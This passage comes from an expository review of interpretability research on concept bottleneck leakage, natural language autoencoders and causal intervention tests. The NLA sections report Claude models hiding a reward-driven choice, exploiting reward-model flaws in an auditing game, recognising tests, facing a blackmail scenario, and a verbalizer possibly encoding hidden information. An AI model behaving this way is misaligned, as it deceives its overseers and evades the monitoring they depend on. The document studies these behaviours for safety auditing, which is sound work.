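Schmalwasser and colleagues tested these ideas on Elements, a set of artificial images of objects that differ in shape, colour and texture. They trained a small network on images with several objects, froze it, and fitted concept layers for classifying single-object images into 36 classes. For each layer, they compared a classifier trained on the concept scores in the usual way with one that applied the correct rules, such as "red, striped and square" for the class of red striped squares. The table also gives the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles) between the learned concept directions and reference directions trained on true labels.

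| Source of the concepts | Cosine similarity | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | Correct rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Out-of-domain images, such as abstract patterns | 0.47 | 77% | 100% | 21% |
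| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.02 | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP labels | 0.05 | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 labels | 0.05 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO labels | 0.02 | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row. With concepts from out-of-domain images, the correct rules give the right class for only 21% of images. With Grounding DINO's labels, they do so for 4%, barely more than the 2.8% expected from guessing. The trained classifier must therefore use the scores in ways that don't fit their names. Someone who read its weights as statements about stripes or squares would misunderstand even the new model.

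The experiment puts Grounding DINO at a disadvantage, since the model was trained on natural photographs and often failed to detect geometric shapes on a white background. But systematic errors also appeared on real photographs. For the first 50 CUB concepts, the mistakes of all three labelling models were significantly correlated with the activations.

None of the alternative measures reliably predicts how well the concepts serve the correct rules. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling models by the average correlation between label errors and activations. It is lowest, and so best, for Grounding DINO at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. With the correct rules, the three models rank in exactly the opposite order. Three such similar values are little evidence either way, but the measure has a clear weakness because it is calculated one neuron at a time.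 An error that equals the sum of 100 independent neurons with equal variance has a correlation of only 0.1 with each, although the 100 neurons together predict it perfectly. The correlation also doesn't reflect how many errors there are, so Schmalwasser and colleagues report the size of the error alongside it.

Cosine similarity fails differently, because it can be low even when a projection is accurate. The projection trained on labels with random errors gets 98% of concepts right, but its cosine similarity is only 0.02. This can happen when the activations don't vary in every direction, because many directions then give the same scores. For example, if the second number of every activation is zero, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 10) produce identical scores, but their cosine similarity is only 0.1.

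Even concept accuracy can mislead. If the 36 classes combine, say, four shapes, three colours and three textures, each image has three of ten concepts, and answering "absent" every time is right 70% of the time. The projection trained on several objects that all share the concept also scores 70%. It probably has the right directions but the wrong cut-off between "present" and "absent", which would explain why the correct rules still work for 99% of images. Grounding DINO's 85% is also less impressive against a 70% baseline.

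The row with random errors also does not quite match the case the theory describes, because its errors are correlated with the concept and with any neuron that tracks it. A flip can remove the concept only where it is present and add it only where it is absent. On average, flipping a share p of labels turns a label c into p + (1 − 2p)c. With p = 0.25, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. The scores move closer together, but a cut-off of 0.5 still separates them.

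### Information leakage

A concept score can be right about its concept and still carry extra information about the answer. Researchers call this leakage. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure it for concept i as

max(0, I(ĉ<sub>i</sub>; y)/H(y) − I(c<sub>i</sub>; y)/H(y)),

where y is the correct class, H(y) is the uncertainty about it in bits, and I is the number of bits by which knowing the score ĉ<sub>i</sub> or the true concept c<sub>i</sub> reduces that uncertainty.

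Suppose the classes are zebra, tiger, horse and lion, all equally common, so H(y) is 2 bits. Knowing whether the animal has stripes leaves two candidates and provides 1 bit. But a stripes score that is always 0.95 for zebras, 0.90 for tigers, 0.10 for horses and 0.05 for lions identifies the animal and provides 2 bits. Leakage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, even though thresholding the score at 0.5 correctly labels every animal as striped or not.

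A concept score can be wrong without leaking information. Suppose a score labelled "stripes" detects hooves, so it is 1 for zebras and horses and 0 for tigers and lions. It provides 1 bit of information, as a correct stripes score would, so its leakage is 0, but it is wrong about half the animals.

Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same separation in Elements. The projection trained on the task's own images made no concept errors, but its trained classifier had a higher score on one published leakage measure (0.56) than the classifier that used out-of-domain concepts (0.41). That score is zero by definition for classifiers that apply the correct rules, no matter how wrong the concepts are.

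A low leakage score can also mean that the model does not use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.05 to 0.11 for three kinds of bottleneck model and 0.002 for a fourth, ECBM. ECBM's score is so low because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead defines leakage by accuracy, as how much a model beats the best possible predictor that knows only the true concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, estimated that limit for the bird photographs. Classifiers given each image's human concept labels identified at most 37.5% of the birds correctly, whereas reported accuracies for common bottleneck models exceed 70%. Only one person annotated each image, so the labels are noisy and 37.5% is not a strict ceiling.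 The gap is still large, and the 58.8% accuracy of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc model is also well above the estimate.

To find the source of the extra accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues trained models to predict the concepts, then measured how well a linear probe could identify the species from the concept scores alone. The probe was right 72% of the time when each score could depend on the whole image, but only 43% of the time when each score came from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Much of the information about species therefore came from outside the small region where a person would look for the concept.

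### Limiting leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each score to "present" or "absent", which removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.90 in the animal example. Alshami and colleagues found that rounded concepts leak less, but that models using them are often less accurate and harder to train. Rounding also can't help if the labels reveal the class. In the usual version of CUB, all images of a species share the same concept labels, so a model can get every concept right by recognising the species. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of a standard bottleneck trained on these labels, the probe's accuracy fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%. With separate labels for each image, it fell from 57.2% to 52.1%.

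Srivastava and colleagues limit the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class, usually to five. This makes it harder to rebuild the activation from the concepts, although random concepts still did well on CUB. It also makes short explanations more faithful. In the label-free method without such a limit, keeping only the five largest weights per class changed 49% of decisions, so a list of the top five concepts would have left out much of what determined the answer. The same cut changed 0.12% of decisions in Srivastava and colleagues' model.

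However, their use of Grounding DINO can also cause leakage. For each training image, they search only for concepts on the list for its correct class, so the concept labels partly encode the class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports this leakage and proposes using concepts that the original model has already learned and limiting how many contribute to a decision.

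*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or its class, so any accuracy above chance must come from another source. In the paper's leakage tests, the label-free method leaked strongly through its continuous scores.

Removing all leakage may not be desirable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes connections that bypass the concepts, like the one in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' hybrid, as a direct route for leakage, but notes that removing them can make a model much worse at its task. Saralajew and colleagues also accept some leakage when the list of concepts is incomplete, as long as researchers identify where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

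## Plain-language descriptions scored by reconstruction

A concept score can carry more information than its name suggests, and a paragraph of English can carry far more of this extra information than a single number. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which use a paragraph of English where other methods use a list of concept values. One language model writes a description of an activation, another rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both for a small reconstruction error. Nobody has to choose the concepts in advance or name dictionary entries afterwards.

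### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with three copies of the model under study. The first, the target, stays frozen and only supplies activations. The second becomes the verbalizer. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector and insert the activation at a placeholder in the prompt, as if it were a word. The third becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activations come from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its final activation into an estimate of the original activation. All activations are scaled to length 1, so only their direction matters.

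Training can't start from plain copies because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input and writes nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a passage on Korean history that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude's list included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. Claude is given the passage but not the activation, so its list is a guess. The verbalizer is trained to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor is trained to do the reverse. The warm start usually gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4.

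The main training then minimizes

L = E‖a − R(z)‖²,

where a is an activation, z is a description that the verbalizer writes for it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each one.
3. Run the descriptions through the reconstructor, and give each description the reward −‖a − R(z)‖².
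4. Update both models. The reconstructor takes a step of ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the activations as targets. The verbalizer takes a step of reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that earned more than others of the same activation. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its warm-start behaviour.

Explained variance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps and ends at 0.6 to 0.8.

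### Why the descriptions need not be true

Suppose a model has only two activations, (1, 0) for French texts and (0, 1) for recipes. The verbalizer describes the French texts as "about chess" and the recipes as "about sailing". If the reconstructor learns to turn "chess" into (1, 0) and "sailing" into (0, 1), the loss is zero and the explained variance is 1, but both descriptions are false.

Any NLA has false counterparts like this. Let s be a reversible code that replaces every description with another. If the verbalizer writes s(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor decodes the text before using it, the estimate is R(s⁻¹(s(z))) = R(z), so the reconstruction loss is the same. Most such codes would be hard for a language model to learn, but the loss does not rule them out. The preference for true descriptions comes from the warm start and the penalty for moving away from it.

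Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue in philosophical terms that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a description can pass this test while misdescribing what the activation does. They compare this to a model's written reasoning, which people may take for a report of how the model reached its answer, and to psychological findings that people's accounts of their own thinking can differ from the process that governs it.

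Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Chalnev was equally cautious about this result, taking it mostly as confirmation that "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

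The loss can also fail to reward a true and informative description. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that the lowest expected error for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that receive that description. Imagine four equally common activations that point right, left, up and down. Describing one as "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But right and left average to zero, so the expected error is 2, the same as with no description at all.

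### Evidence for the descriptions

Even so, the descriptions are readable and often informative after training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around information an activation could be expected to contain, and checked whether a grader could recover it from the description. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. On a set of classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. This NLA had the lowest explained variance of the three but the best scores on four of the five tests, although differences between the models make that comparison hard to interpret.

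The researchers also tested whether the verbalizer had learned to hide information in its choice of words or the order of its points. If it had, rewriting the text should make the reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, and this reduction didn't grow over training. Summarizing the descriptions in two or three sentences or removing their contradictions reduced it more, but those changes also remove information.

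This is good evidence that the information lies in the meaning of the text, but not that the meaning is true. In the example with French texts and recipes, a reconstructor that turns "about chess" into (1, 0) might well do the same with "about a board game with kings and pawns", so a false description could survive paraphrase too.

Another test changes a description and checks whether the target's behaviour changes with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model has written anything, the NLA's description already mentions a rabbit several times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two estimates, scaled to a chosen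 strength, to the real activation:

a + α‖a‖Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(z<sub>edited</sub>) − R(z).

When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

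The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have promoted that word. A further experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 received a request for an odd number and a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference, odd answers became much more common. A change in a random direction had less effect. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

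Both experiments show that the reconstructor can translate words into directions that the target responds to. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true, because two descriptions unrelated to the activation could also give the reconstructor what it needs to produce a direction that leads from rabbits to mice.

### False claims

The description of the rabbit couplet also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which isn't in the prompt. False details like this are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims about the input text and check each one. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of those about people, places and other named things, and 24% of those about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, the NLA's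 description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, so a false claim can help the reconstructor.

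Lek and colleagues give an example of how this might happen. In one source text, a singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", which are all wrong but contain the letters "ell", as the real surname does.

Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Given only the description, a judge model answered questions about the source text and chose the text's true continuation from ten candidates. The judge then checked the description's claims against the source text.

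| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Continuation chosen correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A claim counts as unsupported if the source neither states nor implies it, so some of these claims may be reasonable accounts of what the model predicted would come next. Still, readers can evidently use a description to pick the right continuation 98% of the time even when more than 90% of its claims are unsupported.

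In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, even though true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller open models, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two correlated with explained variance at 0.78 to 0.96.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. It now rewards "horizontal" because the word rules out vertical directions that the noisy copy might otherwise suggest. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. But it still rewards text for predicting the activation, which Lek and colleagues acknowledge may reward unsupported wording.

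Part of the difficulty is that the verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together and can adapt to each other. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes the score this co-trained reconstructor gives from the score an independent one would give. If the pair had come to use "chess" to stand for French, an independent reconstructor wouldn't have learned that code. The paper also judges faithfulness by whether each claim in a description is true of the activation. This is a narrower question than whether the description explains what the model goes on to compute.

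### A deliberately false start

If the warm start is what keeps the descriptions true, a false warm start should produce an autoencoder that reconstructs accurately from false descriptions. In their review of earlier work, Lek and colleagues cite an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that tested this by changing only the guesses Claude supplied. The experiment used Anthropic's code but 20,000 documents instead of 100,000.

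Some changes didn't last through reinforcement learning. When every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the verbalizer learned to add it too, but dropped it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. When Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the body of the guesses, mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. The descriptions had a length limit, and words that don't depend on the activation waste space.

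In the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to identify the relevant features of each passage and then write something related but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained one NLA on these guesses and another on ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims each NLA made about 1,000 new texts. A claim counts as "plausible" if it is true of the text, whether or not people find it convincing.

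| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two finished NLAs differ by only 0.02 in explained variance, but one's descriptions contain about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other's. Training on reconstruction made the false-start NLA's descriptions slightly more truthful and the ordinary NLA's much less truthful.

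One of two explanations the researchers suggest is that a few true statements contain most of the information. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token affects the reconstruction far more than the rest. In a side experiment, the researchers kept only that final paragraph of each guess, and the explained variance was still 0.67.

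The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. Claude's false claims depend on the passage, so they carry information about it, as the misspelled surnames do. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on lists of numbers from another model picks up that model's favourite animal.

The side experiment supports the idea that the last token accounts for most of the reconstruction score. It doesn't rule out the other explanation, that the invented details follow a code, and both could be right. Under either explanation, a high score wouldn't show that most of the description is true. The remaining paragraphs could contain almost anything if the last token is enough, and false details would help the reconstructor if they follow a code.

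The experiment used one small, fairly old model and little data, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to other models. Even its ordinary NLA was much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, although the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower explained variance, 0.61. The low rate for Qwen doesn't seem to be an accident of the small dataset, though, because when Lek and colleagues tested Anthropic's own NLA for the same model, only 7.4% of claims had support in the text. One example is enough to show that an NLA can reconstruct activations well while nearly everything it writes about the text is false.

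### What the activation adds to the text

A true description may still give a researcher no new information. If it only repeats the input text's contents, reading the text would be easier. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

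They studied two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation from the target model into a second model's prompt, without further training. LIT trains the second model to answer questions about what an activation contains, and a model that does this is usually called an activation oracle. In earlier tests of these methods, the target model read about a subject, such as the United States, and the second model had to use the activations to answer a question about it, such as what its currency is.

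Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw the input text and no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this text-only model averaged 64% accuracy, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. Answers based on the recovered text were about as accurate as LIT's on most of the questions. A method can therefore score well on these tests without any information beyond the input.

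Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people to create information that only the target had. When the people's attributes stereotypically fitted their names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people before training the target, this fell to 3%, and LIT's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With entirely made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero on every question.

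They then reversed the roles, so that the second model knew the made-up people and the target didn't. LIT now gave the right answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, even though the target didn't have that information. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses from a short list of options, but the options came from the second model.

Failing to find the made-up attributes is weaker evidence. In a later version of the test with at most ten options per attribute, even a linear probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time, so the activations may not have held the information in an easily readable form. Li and colleagues also used models with about 8 billion parameters and didn't test NLAs.

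In an NLA, the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so the two have much the same knowledge. This makes a mismatch less likely but makes the source of a claim harder to trace. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an auditing game with a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the flaws of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of those flaws. The NLA's own training used only generic text, yet its descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. The verbalizer might have read this from the activation, or it might have remembered it, since it began as a copy of a model trained on those documents. An auditor who wants to know what the model has learned can use the description in either case, but the source matters for a claim about what the model was computing at that token.

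The same question arises for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of it in descriptions for 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and for less than 1% of the real conversations examined. But the test problems are recognizable as tests, so a verbalizer that recovered some of the input text could infer that they were tests even if the target hadn't. As a better check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and added a direction associated with being tested to the target's activations. Signs of awareness became more frequent in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction made them less frequent. The verbalizer was therefore responding to something in the activations that the prompts alone don't determine, but this doesn't establish whether the unmodified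 model recognized that it was being tested.

### From descriptions to hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes rather than trusting individual claims. They also recommend giving more weight to themes that recur across tokens and treating the result as a hypothesis to check by other means.

Their best example concerns an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint cues. The researchers looked for a cause and found training examples in which someone had translated the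 prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These flawed examples would be evidence even if every description had been wrong.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and so did an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output.

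In the auditing game, automated auditors with an NLA identified the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. An NLA fails too often to be used to certify a model, but it can be useful when the alternatives almost never work.

Activation oracles also produce hypotheses, and they let a researcher ask about a particular property, but the question gives the oracle something to guess from. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned Opus 4.6 verbalizers into oracles, simply rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA gets no question, so its unexpected mention of Russian is more informative than an oracle's "yes" to "Is the user Russian?". NLA training wasn't clearly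 the best preparation for an oracle. A simpler method, which trains a model to reproduce the words just before an activation, often did about as well with less computing power.

NLAs need a lot of compute, which limits their use. The verbalizer writes around 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. In May 2026 Anthropic also called the method impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

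Anthropic has instead used NLAs for audits, including those of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. The need for monitoring has grown since then. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand models completely to work that can help safety now or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may catch less. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that monitor activations directly. Investigations of unwanted behaviour, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions, also often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

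Omissions in a description matter as much to a monitor as fabrications. In an Anthropic test that gives Claude the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions of 50 random tokens per response and found signs of this suspicion less often there than in the model's own writing. The written suspicion took up only a small part of a long response, so random sampling would often miss it. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to it didn't mention a test.

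## Interventions: testing whether the model uses what was extracted

An activation can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use, as in the example where u marked French texts perfectly but the output depended only on v. Changing u and v one at a time and observing the output shows which one the network uses.

Neural networks are unusually well suited to intervention experiments. As Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, researchers can see everything inside a network. Anyone with the weights can run the same input twice and change one internal value the second time, so any difference between the outputs must come from that change.

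### Removing, steering and swapping

Ablation removes a feature by subtracting its contribution from the activation. If the feature has direction d and value z, the activation a becomes a − zd. In the meadow photograph, grass has the value 5 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), so removing it turns (3, 4) into (0, 0). The meadow score drops from 11 to 0, which shows that the score depended on that feature. However, removing a feature can have little effect even when the model was using it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that some parts of language models are normally idle and take over when a researcher disables another part.

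Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the activation a, giving a + αd. Adding one unit of the stripes direction turns (3, 4) into (4, 4) and raises the meadow score to 12. This shows that the later layers respond to the direction, but they would respond the same way even if no real photograph varied along it.

Swapping takes the new value from another input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher stores one component's activation from the first sentence and inserts it while the model processes the second. If the model now answers "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark that the model uses. To swap only along a direction v of length 1, the researcher computes

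a<sub>base</sub> + (v · a<sub>source</sub> − v · a<sub>base</sub>)v,

where the base is the input the model is processing and the source is the input that supplies the value. A swap is a stricter test than removal because it predicts a particular new answer.

### Testing an algorithm

Swaps can also test a hypothesis about a whole computation. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z.

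Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the hypothetical algorithm, replacing S with its value from the source gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then makes the matching change in the network by replacing the activation at L with the one that (4, 5, 6) produces. The hypothesis passes if the network also outputs 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that it passes:

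IIA = (pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap) / (all pairs of base and source).

If the algorithm and the network agree on every pair, and swaps of the algorithm's other variables also match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same effect.

With digits from 0 to 9, there are a million pairs. The scores below come from counting and assume that every digit is equally common.

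| What the network does at L | Output for the example pair | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Stores x + y, then adds z | 12 | 100% |
| Stores x + y, but later layers ignore it | 6 | 6.7% |
| Stores y + z, then adds x | 12 | 6.7% |
| Stores the whole sum | 15 | 10% |
| Stores x and y separately, then adds all three | 12 | 100% |

A probe would find x + y at L in the second network as easily as in the first, but the swap distinguishes them. The third network gives 12 only because the source's first and last digits both happen to be 3 higher than the base's, so a single pair is weak evidence. The last network is a more serious problem because it passes every test without ever adding x and y first. Swapping x and y together has the same effect as swapping their sum. A perfect score therefore shows that the later layers use what L contains as the algorithm would use x + y, but not that the addition has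 already happened.

A network can also give the right outputs without passing the intervention test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that answers all four possible inputs of a small logic problem correctly, so its output fidelity would be 100%, but its IIA is 81.25%. Two variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs give 32 swaps, and the network and the algorithm disagree on six of them.

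Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The correct answers came from an algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results. A version of the language model BERT, which was 88% accurate, partly followed that algorithm's structure. A simpler network, which was 46% accurate, showed no sign of doing so.

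These tests need a location for each variable, but a variable may lie along a direction that crosses many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the activations before the swap and reverses the rotation afterwards. Its method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation until swaps change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a case where this was necessary, in a network that decides whether two pairs of objects are both "same" or both "different". Researchers could not match the obvious algorithm to separate groups of neurons, but they could after a change of coordinates.

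### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

Swapping an entire layer's activation would transfer nearly all the model's information about the source input, so it would pass many tests without isolating any concept. RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, uses entities with several attributes, such as a city's country, continent and language, and tests whether an intervention changes one attribute while leaving the others unchanged.

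If a researcher has a feature for a city's country and copies its value from a sentence about Tokyo into one about Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. RAVEL measures how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same, then averages the two scores. Copying the whole activation would get close to 100% on the first score and 0% on the second, and changing nothing would do the reverse. Both average about 50%, so only a feature that isolates the attribute can score much higher.

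The test assumes that the model stores the attributes separately. If a model infers a city's continent from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia, so RAVEL would penalize a feature that describes the model correctly.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

The methods so far test a concept or algorithm that a researcher has already proposed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) try to find the steps behind an answer without a prior hypothesis. They train a cross-layer transcoder to replace all of a language model's feed-forward layers, and call the result a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer model had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts whose next word the original predicted correctly with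 less than 80% confidence.

A stand-in that disagrees half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at the original model's values. They also add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at each layer and token. This local replacement model gives exactly the original's output for that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

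An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model reaches its output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, which Ameisen and colleagues call error nodes. An edge from s to t has the weight

A<sub>s→t</sub> = a<sub>s</sub>w<sub>s→t</sub>,

where a<sub>s</sub> is the activation of s and w<sub>s→t</sub> is the strength of the connection. A feature with activation 2 and connection strength 0.5 contributes 1 to the next feature's input, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input.

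Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation cannot be traced back past them. For a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

Two scores measure how much of the graph the features account for. For both, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' direct inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by how much each node matters to the output. The replacement score is the share of paths to the output that start at an input token instead of an error node.

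Suppose a token activates one feature, which activates a second, which produces the output. The two features and the output each get 80% of their input from the previous step and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 80%, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 51%. A different transcoder that merged the two features into one would reduce the three steps to two and raise the replacement score to 64% without improving any single step.

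This helps explain the published numbers. For one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones.

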